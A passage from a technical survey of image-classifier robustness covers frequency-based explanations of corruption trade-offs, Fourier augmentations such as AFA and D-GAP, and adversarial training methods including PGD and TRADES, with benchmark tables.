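Filters test the frequency explanation better than noise training does, because noise training might also change a network in other ways. Removing high frequencies, without any noise in training, improved accuracy on noise and blur but reduced it on fog and contrast, just as noise training did. On ImageNet, a mild high-pass filter had the opposite effect, raising accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 64.6% and on contrast from 44.5% to 49.1%, while lowering it on Gaussian noise to 39.8%. Some ensembles exploit this trade-off by giving different frequencies to different networks.

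Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, changed the network's sensitivity instead of its input. They used a training penalty to shift the Jacobian, the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the pixels, towards low or high frequencies. On four image datasets, a low-frequency bias helped against high-frequency corruptions and hurt on low-frequency ones, and a high-frequency bias had the opposite effect. The losses can be larger than the average gain. In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025), a penalty that favours low-frequency features raised a ResNet-18's mean accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 0.3 points, but fog accuracy fell from 70.8% to 68.8% and clean accuracy by 0.6 points.

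### Fog noise, and other trouble for the explanation

Yin and colleagues tested whether training on low-frequency noise helps in fog. They measured how strongly the fog corruption changes each wave, then generated random noise with the same typical strength at each one. Training on this "fog noise" made the network more robust to low-frequency waves in the heat map, but the network did much worse on the fog corruption itself than one with standard training, which suggests that the trade-off is not only a matter of frequency.

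| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training (%) | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| Fog-noise training (%) | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 |

They suggest that low and high frequencies are not interchangeable. Natural images have most of their energy in low frequencies, so a network loses little by learning to ignore fine detail but much more by ignoring coarse structure. Another likely reason is that fog noise matches fog only in the strength of each wave. It draws the waves independently of one another and of the photograph, whereas fog forms connected clouds and reduces the contrast of whatever is behind them.

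Fog also changes an image's higher frequencies, not just its low ones. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) repeats the measurement of fog's effect on the image spectrum but plots it on a logarithmic scale, which shows higher-frequency changes that are invisible on the original scale.

Training on other corruptions also did little to improve accuracy in fog. Yin and colleagues trained networks on all the available corruptions except one and tested them on the one left out. Accuracy rose from 67.7% to 93.4% on unseen shot noise and from 82.3% to 90.2% on unseen contrast changes, but only from 90.0% to 90.6% on unseen fog.

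AutoAugment did better, even though the researchers had removed its brightness and contrast operations. It reached 94.6% accuracy in fog and improved accuracy on every corruption in the full CIFAR-10-C results except pixelation. So the trade-off is a property of particular training methods, and varied augmentation can avoid most of it. The heat map still showed that the AutoAugment network was less robust than the standard network at some frequencies.

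Adversarial examples don't fit a simple frequency account either. Attacks on the standard network spread their changes evenly across frequencies, so the changes contained a higher share of fine detail than photographs do. Attacks on the adversarially trained network concentrated on low frequencies. Because an attacker can adapt to whatever frequencies a defence removes, Yin and colleagues argue that we should not expect JPEG compression and similar filters to withstand a worst-case attack. Even without a search, adding a single strong wave (a norm of 24) could push ImageNet accuracy below 10% while people could still recognise the picture.

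Heat maps are still used, for example in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026), which compares networks with many of their weights removed. Its heat maps cover only CIFAR-10, and it leaves a frequency analysis of its ImageNet gains to future work.

### Removing or swapping parts of the spectrum

One kind of frequency-domain augmentation deletes part of an image's spectrum during training. In *Robust Image Classification Using A Low-Pass Activation Function and DCT Augmentation*, Hossain, Teng and colleagues (2020) apply the discrete cosine transform (DCT), a relative of the Fourier transform that uses only cosine waves. They drop the components whose coefficients fall below a chosen threshold and turn the rest back into an image. This removes mostly fine detail, but also some coarse structure.

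They pair this with a new activation function, which is applied to each feature value inside the network. The usual one, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Their simpler version also compresses any value $x$ above a cut-off $A$ to $A + \alpha(x-A)$. With $A = 6$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, a value of 10 becomes 6.2. This limits large values, not fast variation across the image as the name "low-pass" suggests. It helps with noise because noise tends to produce unusually large feature values.

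Combining a version that has two cut-offs with the DCT augmentation raised a Wide ResNet's average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 72.7% to 89.2%. Average accuracy on the four noise types rose from 55% to 87%, accuracy on fog from 81.7% to 91.2%, and accuracy on contrast from 74.1% to 80.7%. Accuracy on clean images did not fall. On the harder TinyImageNet-C, accuracy on fog rose by five points, but accuracy on contrast did not improve (33.4% before, 33.2% after). The augmentation alone accounts for a modest part of the CIFAR-10-C gain. With ordinary ReLU, accuracy reached 77.1% in one of the paper's tables and 79.1% in another.

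Hossain and colleagues call blur a low-frequency corruption because it leaves an image with mostly low frequencies. Yin and colleagues class many blurs as high-frequency because they consider the difference between the original and the blurred image, which lies in the high frequencies.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Amplitude-Phase Recombination*, swap part of the spectrum instead of deleting it. Each Fourier coefficient is a complex number with an amplitude, which is the strength of the wave, and a phase, which fixes where its crests fall. Writing $\mathcal{A}_x$ for all the amplitudes of image $x$ and $\mathcal{P}_x$ for all its phases, the spectrum is $\mathcal{F}_x = \mathcal{A}_x \otimes e^{i\mathcal{P}_x}$, where $\otimes$ multiplies element by element. The method takes the phases of one training image $x_i$ and the amplitudes of another, $x_j$:

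$$\mathrm{APR}(x_i, x_j) = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{A}_{x_j}\otimes e^{i\mathcal{P}_{x_i}}\big).$$

The new image keeps the label of $x_i$ because phase preserves the layout, while amplitude carries much of the texture and contrast. For example, let $x_i$ be the row 0, 4, 0, 0, which has a bright speck at the second pixel, and let $x_j$ be the row 4, 2, 0, 2, which has a soft bump that peaks at the first pixel (the row wraps round). The formula gives 2, 4, 2, 0, which is as soft as $x_j$ but peaks at the second pixel, as $x_i$ does.

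Their motive was a series of examples in which networks classified images by their amplitudes. When they gave a picture of a revolver the amplitudes of a jigsaw puzzle, a network classified it as a jigsaw, although people could still see the revolver. These examples were selected, so they show that the failure happens but don't measure how often.

A variant combines the amplitudes of one altered copy of an image with the phases of another, differently altered copy. Using both variants cut a Wide ResNet's CIFAR-10-C error from 26.9% to 9.1%, compared with 11.2% for AugMix. The swap alters every frequency, including the low ones that fog changes, so in principle it need not sacrifice accuracy in fog for robustness to noise. But the results were much less impressive when other researchers tested the method on ImageNet.

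### Adding waves to the training images

The heat map's waves can also be used to augment training images. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis, 2022) adds them to the operations AugMix chooses from, such as rotation and posterising, to create AugSVF. Each wave has a random direction and a norm between 1 and 2. AugSVF samples evenly over frequencies because most possible waves have high frequencies, so sampling evenly over waves would rarely pick a low one.

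| Error | Standard | Waves only | AugMix | AugSVF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean (%) | 5.7 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| CIFAR-10-C (%) | 27.0 | 18.1 | 10.9 | 9.9 |
| CIFAR-100, clean (%) | 25.5 | 27.8 | 24.2 | 24.9 |
| CIFAR-100-C (%) | 53.6 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 34.8 |
| CIFAR-10, most harmful single wave of norm 2 (%) | 88 | – | 83 | 15 |

AugSVF protects strongly against waves, even those twice as strong as any in training, on which its average error was 19% compared with AugMix's 53%. On ordinary corruptions, it improves on AugMix by only 1 to 1.5 percentage points. This smaller gain doesn't come simply from having more operations, since adding brightness, colour, contrast and sharpness changes to AugMix left its CIFAR-10-C error at 10.9%, even though those changes overlap with the test corruptions. AugSVF also made the network's confidence match its accuracy more closely.

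At the highest severity, AugSVF improved accuracy by more than ten points on several noise and digital corruptions, but it did worse than AugMix on impulse noise and contrast, so part of the old trade-off had returned. Soklaski and colleagues leave open whether robustness to waves in some range of frequencies reliably predicts robustness to corruptions made up mainly of those frequencies. They also found that earlier heat maps, which gave the wave a random sign in each colour channel, had missed a weakness. AugMix looks fairly robust on those maps, but when the wave had the same sign in all three channels, high-frequency waves of norm 2 raised its error on CIFAR-10 to about 80%.

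Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation (AFA), from *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap* (Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio, 2024), keeps the wave images separate from the others. It works as follows for each training image.

1. For each colour channel $c$, draw a frequency $f_c$ uniformly between 1 and the image's width in pixels, and a direction $\omega_c$ uniformly between 0 and $\pi$. These define a wave $A_{f_c,\omega_c}$ with a norm of 1.
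2. Draw a strength $\sigma_c$ from an exponential distribution, so that weak waves are common and very strong ones rare.
3. Add the wave and clip the result to the valid range, $x^a_c = \mathrm{Clamp}_{[0,1]}(x_c + \sigma_c A_{f_c,\omega_c})$.
4. Make a second copy of the image with an ordinary method such as AugMix, or with just the usual crops and flips.
5. Pass both copies through the network and train on the average of their losses.

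If $\hat y$ is the prediction for the ordinary copy and $y^a$ the prediction for the wave copy, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(\hat y, y) + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(y^a, y)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and $y$ is the correct label. The second half is the auxiliary loss. Unlike AugMix's consistency loss, it asks for the right answer on the altered copy and not just for agreement.

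Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale features using their average and spread over a group of images. Striped images would distort these statistics, so AFA gives them their own set of normalisation layers and discards that set at test time. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 with standard training had 78.3% accuracy on clean images and 48.3% on corrupted ones. Sending the striped images through the ordinary layers gave 72.3% on clean images and 58.7% on corrupted ones, while using separate layers gave 77.9% and 62.5%.

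AFA picks its waves at random rather than searching for the most harmful one, although Vaish and colleagues describe the wave images as adversarial. It therefore takes only about twice the computation of standard training, compared with about eight times for AugMax, which does search for harmful mixtures of AugMix's operations. With the same consistency loss, the two methods had nearly equal mCEs on ImageNet with a ResNet-18 (80.4% for AFA, 80.6% for AugMax).

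They also tested amplitude-phase recombination, using both variants together. The results below are for a ResNet-50. PRIME, another augmentation method, draws its transformations from deliberately broad distributions.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C mCE (%) | ImageNet-R accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6 | 76.7 | 36.2 |
| Standard + AFA | 76.5 | 68.0 | 38.1 |
| Amplitude-phase recombination | 71.9 | 72.7 | 34.9 |
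| Amplitude-phase recombination + AFA | 74.4 | 66.7 | 38.7 |
| AugMix | 74.7 | 72.0 | 33.0 |
| AugMix + AFA | 75.6 | 62.9 | 36.3 |
| PRIME | 72.1 | 64.9 | 38.5 |
| PRIME + AFA | 74.5 | 59.2 | 40.9 |

Amplitude-phase recombination alone improved mCE by four points but lowered clean accuracy by almost four. AFA improved every method in the table and also raised clean accuracy, which is unusual for a defence. The smaller ResNet-18 gained less from AFA alone: its mCE fell from 84.7% to 81.0%, and it lost 0.7 points of clean accuracy. A compact transformer gained more, with its mCE falling from 70.7% to 61.0%.

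Among corruption types, AFA's clearest gains were on noise. It also helped greatly on a companion benchmark that includes single-frequency noise and concentric sine waves, but these closely resemble AFA's training images, so that result is weak evidence of robustness to unfamiliar corruptions. In heat maps, AFA improved robustness mainly at middle and high frequencies. It is therefore a good addition to other augmentation, but there is little evidence that it fixes the weakness in fog.

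Frequency methods no longer lead on the small benchmarks. In their own papers, AugSVF, amplitude-phase recombination and AFA have best CIFAR-10-C accuracies between 90% and 91.4%, while Siedel and colleagues reached 93.5% with stylised synthetic images.

### Choosing the frequencies by gradient

*D-GAP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) chooses frequencies according to how sensitive the network is to them, which AFA does not consider. D-GAP needs labelled images from familiar sources and unlabelled images from the place where the model will be used, such as a new hospital. This gives it a large advantage over the methods above, which use no data from the test conditions, so the scores are not comparable.

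Given a labelled image $x_1$ and an unlabelled image $x_2$ from the new setting, D-GAP first calculates how much the loss would respond to a change in each amplitude of $x_1$:

$$G(u,v) = \left|\frac{\partial\,\ell(f_\theta(x_1),y)}{\partial \mathcal{A}_{x_1}(u,v)}\right|.$$

It rescales these sensitivities into mixing weights $D(u,v)$ between 0 and 1, with larger weights where the network is more sensitive, and blends the amplitudes:

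$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{mix}} = (1-D)\,\mathcal{A}_{x_1} + D\,\mathcal{A}_{x_2}.$$

Suppose a wave has amplitude 10 in the labelled image and 4 in the other. A weight of 0.7 on the other image gives 5.8, and a weight of 0.2 gives 8.8. D-GAP blends the amplitudes within a square region of the spectrum and keeps the phases from $x_1$. This can leave the picture blurred or streaky, so the final step mixes in a pixel-by-pixel blend of the two images. The method aims to disrupt the frequencies the network relies on most, in case they are specific to the original source.

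The researchers used four datasets with real shifts. For two of them, they report the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and suits data with classes of very unequal size.

| Performance in the new setting | No augmentation | Best general method | Fixed low-frequency mask | D-GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, new camera locations (F1, %) | 31.2 | 34.7 | 36.0 | 36.8 |
| Tumour detection, new hospitals (accuracy, %) | 91.4 | 92.2 | 96.1 | 96.4 |
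| Bird calls, new habitats and microphones (F1, %) | 30.1 | 35.1 | 38.4 | 40.7 |
| Galaxy shapes, new telescopes (accuracy, %) | 54.3 | 74.1 | 80.5 | 83.4 |

The fixed-mask column shows a variant that replaces the gradient-based weights with a simple rule favouring low frequencies. This variant beats the best general method on all four datasets, so much of the benefit comes from blending amplitudes with images from the new setting. Using gradients adds 0.3 to 2.9 points, and D-GAP takes 3.7 times as long per training step as ordinary training. The evidence that sensitive frequencies are source-specific is also weak. On the galaxy images, the most sensitive tenth of frequencies overlapped by 0.555 between different classes from the same source and by 0.545 between the same class from different sources, where 1 would be complete overlap.

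### Changes of shape, style and context

Frequency analysis is most useful for shifts that change the amplitudes of waves across the whole image, as noise does. Many shifts rearrange the content instead. Bending an object, for example, moves its edges, which mainly changes the phases of the waves. People could still recognise the revolver after its image was given the amplitudes of the jigsaw image, so amplitudes leave out much of what identifies an object.

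AFA's gains shrink accordingly. Adding it to standard training raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by 7.0 points on ImageNet-C, 5.0 on corruptions that follow the scene's 3D geometry, and 1.9 on the renditions in ImageNet-R. A ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-R fell slightly with AFA, from 33.1% to 32.8%.

Style is a mixed case because brushwork and texture leave some trace in the amplitudes. On PACS, D-GAP raised average accuracy from 84.1% to 89.0%, and accuracy on sketches from 76.8% to 86.0%. On the clip art in OfficeHome, the gain was only 2.5 points, from 52.7% to 55.2%.

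Filtering cannot isolate the information a model needs either, because objects usually span many frequencies. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, by removing more and more of the high or the low frequencies. Removing either kind eventually changed answers, and the model's preference for its original answer usually weakened gradually beforehand.

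Unusual context is even harder to handle. When a tortoise is in the water, both the animal and the water contain coarse and fine detail, so no frequency filter can keep one and remove the other. The wildlife cameras pose a similar problem because each location has its own background. Even with D-GAP, the F1 score was 51.9% at familiar locations and 36.8% at new ones. For tumour detection, where hospitals differ largely in the colour and density of their stains, accuracy was 98.6% at familiar hospitals and 96.4% at new ones. The gap is far smaller for tumour detection, where the shift is closer to a change in the image's overall appearance, though the datasets differ in other ways too.

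## What does adversarial training protect against, and what does it cost?

Most augmentation methods choose their alterations at random. Adversarial training instead searches for the most harmful change within the perturbation radius, so its full objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big].$$

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers usually approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One training step with a max-norm radius $\epsilon$ of 8/255 and a step size $\alpha$ of 2/255 goes as follows.

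1. Start with no change ($\delta = 0$) or with a random change inside the radius.
2. Run $x+\delta$ through the network and calculate how the loss responds to each pixel value. The parameters stay fixed.
3. Move every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. Then project, which means cutting back any change that exceeds the radius or takes a pixel outside the valid range.
4. Repeat the calculation and the move several times, often ten.
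5. Compute the loss on the final image with the original label, and update the parameters to lower it.

Each round of the search is therefore

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\big[\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big)\big],$$

where $\Pi$ is the projection. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 on a scale of 0 to 255, and a brighter value always raises the loss. The pixel moves to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and then stays at 108 because the projection undoes every further step.

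With ten rounds of search, each update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as in standard training. A single round with a step as long as the radius, the method Goodfellow and colleagues used to alter the panda, only about doubles the computation. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) reports that training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 this way took 1.3 hours, compared with 0.8 hours for standard training. The single-step method works well at small radii, but at larger ones it can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network withstands the single-step attack while remaining vulnerable to PGD.

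### Why a search does more damage than noise

A linear model shows why the search matters. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1, and the radius is 0.03. An attacker who raises every input by 0.03 raises the score by $100\times 0.003 = 0.3$. If each input instead moves up or down by 0.03 at random, most of the changes cancel, and the score changes with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100}\times 0.003 = 0.03$, a tenth of the attack's effect.

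With equal weights, this ratio is the square root of the number of inputs. A typical ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so the ratio would be about 388, which makes robustness to random noise very weak evidence of robustness to an attack.

A perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can change the score of a linear model with weights $w$ by at most $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$ under the max norm and $\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$ under the Euclidean norm. Adversarial training of a linear model therefore acts as a penalty on its weights. Deep networks are also roughly linear over very small changes to the input.

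### TRADES

The objective above trains only on altered images, and the radius is its only control over the balance between clean and robust accuracy. TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), gives developers a separate control. It builds on the fact that robust error is the sum of the ordinary clean error and the boundary error, which is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but would misclassify after some permitted change. If a network misclassifies 10 of 100 unaltered images, and an attack can make it misclassify another 20, its robust error is 30%.

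The TRADES loss has one term for each part:

$$\ell(p(x),y)\;+\;\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big[p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big],$$

where $p(x)$ is the network's class probabilities for image $x$, KL is the same measure of difference as in AugMix, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. Suppose the network gives "dog", the correct label, a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the attacked one, with the rest going to "cat". The first term is 0.105 and the KL term is 0.226. With $\beta = 6$, a common choice, the second part contributes 1.36, so training works mainly on making the two predictions agree. A smaller $\beta$ favours clean accuracy.

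This is close to AugMix's consistency loss, with a search in place of random copies.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

The best-known argument that robustness costs accuracy comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019). The paper considers data with one sturdy cue and many weak ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the sturdy cue matches the label 95% of the time and that no small change can flip it. Each of 10,000 weak cues is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other.

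A single weak cue is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who moves every weak cue by 0.06 reverses that average, and a classifier that relies on it is then almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the sturdy cue has 95% accuracy with or without the attack, which is nearly five points below the clean accuracy of the average. Their theorem implies that with these numbers, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

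The argument depends on the attack being strong enough to make the weak cues of one class look like those of the other, which may not be true for real photographs. People's answers don't change when pixel values move by 8/255, so the information needed for the right answer must still be there. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the distances between images of different classes in several standard datasets. These were more than twice the usual attack radii, so a classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy on those images exists.

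The remaining explanation for the loss of accuracy on clean images is a shortage of data. The network has to learn the right answer throughout a region around each image, and a limited training set may not determine that answer. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, cite a proof that fitting adversarial examples from a small sample can raise clean error even when the labels contain no noise. If this is the main cause, more data should reduce the loss, and several methods try to do this with unlabelled images.

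Clarysse and colleagues also show that with very few images, adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy itself. They study attacks that remove information about the object, such as covering part of it or darkening it. In their linear model, the first input is $+r/2$ for one class and $-r/2$ for the other, and all the other inputs are noise. The attack moves the first input towards the other class by up to $\epsilon$, so training on attacked examples shrinks the signal but not the noise. When there are fewer examples than inputs, the classifier can fit the labels using the noise, and its weight on the signal relative to the noise is proportional to $r-2\epsilon$. With $r = 12$ and $\epsilon = 4.5$, that relative weight is a quarter of what standard training gives.

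Adversarial training also raised the robust error of a ResNet-50 trained on fewer than 200 images to tell land birds from water birds while an attacker darkened or brightened the bird. With more images, it lowered the error. At 20 images, adversarial training made the attack slightly less likely to change the network's answer, but this gain was smaller than the increase in errors on clean images. An attack that masked small squares of CIFAR-10 images gave a similar pattern. These training sets are very small and the attacks hide part of the evidence, so the results are a reason for caution in specialised systems with little data, but they don't show that adversarial training is harmful in general.

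### The measured cost

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. It reports clean and robust accuracy but not the accuracy of a comparable network with standard training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that comparison for 186 adversarially trained models. The last column below uses only models with a standard accuracy available for exactly the same architecture.

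| Dataset and radius | Models | Mean clean accuracy (%) | Mean robust accuracy (%) | Clean gap to best standard model (points) | Clean gap to same architecture (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max norm 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | −12.0 | −7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | −7.7 | −4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, max norm 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | −29.5 | −14.0 (10 models) |
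| ImageNet, max norm 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | −17.9 | −8.5 (30 models) |

Comparing adversarially trained models with the best standard model overstates how much accuracy adversarial training loses, because the standard model may also have a better architecture and far more training data. Bunzel tries to correct for the difference in training data by excluding models that used extra images, but the best score stays the same on every dataset. On ImageNet, that score still belongs to CoCa, which was trained on huge outside image collections, so the labels used to exclude models are unreliable.

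Comparing networks of the same architecture comes closest to isolating the effect of the training method, but 94 of the 184 matches that Bunzel found use a related network as a stand-in. This causes a serious error on CIFAR-100. The gap for the most robust model there implies that its stand-in has a standard accuracy of 95.3%, which is the stand-in's score on CIFAR-10. The main standard networks in the CIFAR-100 comparison score between 73% and 81%. The average gap is 17.5 points with the stand-ins and 14.0 without them. The lower figure is safer, though it rests on only ten models.

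The exact matches have weaknesses too. The standard scores come from other developers' training recipes, and about a quarter of the robust models on the two max-norm CIFAR tracks used extra data, which probably hides some of the loss of accuracy. Several of the paper's figure captions also contradict its tables. One caption gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model, but the average in the tables is 87.5%.

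The loss of clean accuracy has shrunk over time. RobustBench's ImageNet models from 2019 average 62.6% clean accuracy, and those from 2024 average 77.4%, partly because newer architectures are better. The most robust ImageNet model has 78.8% clean and 62.1% robust accuracy, and the most robust CIFAR-10 model has 93.6% and 75.3%. According to Bunzel, the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Among robust CIFAR-10 models at radius 8/255, a mixture of a standard and a robust classifier comes closest to the clean accuracy of the best standard model, with a gap of 4.3 points.

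Adversarial training gives networks protection that augmentation doesn't. In the PixMix tests, every ImageNet model fell to zero accuracy at a max-norm radius of 2/255, whereas RobustBench's ImageNet models average 46.7% at 4/255. However, Kireev and colleagues note that this protection does not extend far beyond the radius used in training, and other researchers have found that max-norm robustness does not carry over to small rotations and shifts.

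### Fog, contrast and the choice of radius

Researchers long disagreed about whether adversarial training also helps with ordinary corruptions. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, tested publicly available ImageNet networks and found large losses in accuracy. A standard ResNet-50 averaged 39.2% on ImageNet-C, while an adversarially trained one averaged 29.1%. For a ResNet-152, the average fell from 45.0% to 35.0%, with accuracy dropping from 49.1% to 4.6% in fog and from 42.8% to 9.3% under contrast changes. The ResNet-152 gained about three points on snow and almost four on pixelation.

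Kireev and colleagues objected that earlier studies had used networks trained to resist attacks and had not tuned the perturbation radius for corruptions. They trained ResNet-18s at many radii. On CIFAR-10-C, standard training averaged 74.6% accuracy. Adversarial training averaged 73.8% at the usual max-norm radius of 8/255, but 82.7% at 1/255. Accuracy also rose and then fell as the Euclidean radius increased.

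| Euclidean training radius | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise (%) | 47.1 | 59.6 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| JPEG compression (%) | 79.3 | 86.0 | 89.9 | 90.2 | 89.9 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
| Frost (%) | 80.6 | 84.4 | 87.5 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| Fog (%) | 88.5 | 86.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 71.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast (%) | 76.4 | 72.3 | 65.9 | 63.5 | 59.3 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
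| Average over 15 corruptions (%) | 74.6 | 78.2 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

The two papers therefore agree about fog and contrast, where accuracy falls at every radius, as the frequency explanation predicts. They differ on the average, and the radius explains much of the difference. A small radius brings most of the gains on noise, blur and compression and lowers clean accuracy only slightly, from 95.1% with standard training to 93.6% at a radius of 0.1. A large radius adds little on those corruptions and makes the network worse at the task in general.

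The loss of general accuracy also explains much of the drop that Rusak and colleagues measured. Their adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 60.5%, compared with 75.2% for the standard network. Both networks kept roughly half of their clean accuracy on ImageNet-C. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) likewise found a nearly constant ratio between ImageNet-C accuracy and clean accuracy across twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks.

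The dataset also matters. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best radius raised average corruption accuracy only from 47.5% to 48.4%. Kireev and colleagues used the subset because tuning the radius on the full dataset would have taken too much compute, so neither paper shows a gain for adversarial training against ordinary attacks on full ImageNet-C. They also chose their radii on the test corruptions, although using the four spare corruption types instead gave the same accuracies.

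On CIFAR-10-C, the gain at a radius of 0.1 appears in the mean corruption error (mCE) as well as in a simple average. With the standard network set at 100, as in Yin and colleagues' tests, the mCE at this radius is about 80, compared with 108 for their adversarially trained network. In fog, however, the adversarially trained network has an error rate of 22.5%, compared with 11.5% for the standard network.

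AdvProp, a variant of adversarial training, avoids most of the loss in fog. It trains on both clean and adversarial images and gives the adversarial ones their own normalisation layers, as AFA does with its striped images. In tests by Kireev and colleagues, its accuracy in fog was 88.2%, almost the same as with standard training, but it gained less on Gaussian noise (77.0%) and still lost eight points on contrast. Its average accuracy of 82.9% was close to that of ordinary adversarial training.

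Another option is to redefine what counts as a small perturbation. Pixel distances are a poor guide to how different two images look, since shifting a picture slightly can change many pixel values. Kireev and colleagues therefore let the attacker alter the network's internal features as well as its input, with a separate limit at each of several layers. This approximates a search under a learned measure of visual similarity, but with less computation. It raised average accuracy to 84.1% on CIFAR-10-C and 48.8% on the ImageNet subset, and training took 1.8 hours on CIFAR-10. A more direct version of the search took 9.4 hours and reached 80.6%. The attacker can also search over simulated weather instead of pixel or feature changes.

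Small-radius adversarial training also makes a network's confidence match its accuracy more closely on corrupted images. With a Euclidean radius of 0.1, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 16.6% to 10.5% on CIFAR-10-C but rose from 2.9% to 3.7% on clean images.

### Adversarial noise, and overfitting to one noise level

The poor results with public models led Rusak and colleagues to restrict the attacker. Ordinary adversarial examples contain patterns that stretch across many pixels. In adversarial noise training, the attacker may choose only the statistical distribution of the noise and must draw each pixel's noise independently from it.

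A small generator network turns ordinary Gaussian noise into noise with a different distribution, which the method scales to a fixed Euclidean size. Training alternates between updating the generator to raise the classifier's loss and updating the classifier to lower it. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% receives noise from the current generator, and 20% receives noise from earlier versions so that the classifier stays robust to them. At regular intervals, a new generator trained from scratch replaces the old one. A second version of the generator lets neighbouring pixels share noise, which produces small clumps that look a little like snow.

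The learned adversarial noise is much more damaging than Gaussian noise. For a standard ResNet-50, the median Euclidean norm needed to change a correct answer was 16.2 for adversarial noise and 39.0 for Gaussian noise. The next table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50s on clean images and ImageNet-C.

| Training | Clean (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | ImageNet-C without noise types (%) | Fog (%) | Contrast (%) |
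|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 | 46 | 39 |
| Gaussian noise | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 | 44 | 39 |
| Adversarial noise, independent pixels | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 | 44 | 43 |
| Adversarial noise, clumped | 76.1 | 50.4 | 47.0 | 44 | 41 |
| Adversarial noise, clumped, with stylised images | 74.1 | 52.6 | 50.6 | 55 | 49 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 50.4 | 47 | 51 |

Well-tuned Gaussian noise provides most of the benefit, and the learned noise adds one or two points. Because ImageNet-C includes noise, the column that excludes the noise types is the fairer test, and AugMix beats both kinds of noise training there. Adversarial noise training avoids the collapse in fog and under contrast changes, with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but it protects much less against real attacks than ordinary adversarial training does. At a max-norm radius of 0.001, accuracy was 18.1% for the standard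 network, 28.6% after adversarial noise training and 58.5% after ordinary adversarial training.

Training on noisy images can specialise a network in one amount of noise. Kireev and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network entirely on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05, then measured its loss at other noise levels. The loss was lowest just below 0.05 and higher for both stronger and weaker noise. This happens because, in high dimensions, a Gaussian noise pattern with standard deviation $\sigma$ over $d$ values almost always has a length close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, which here is $0.05\times\sqrt{3072}$, or 2.77. Training therefore covers a thin shell around each image but not the space inside it. Adversarial training covers the inside as well, because the attacker may use any change up to the allowed radius.

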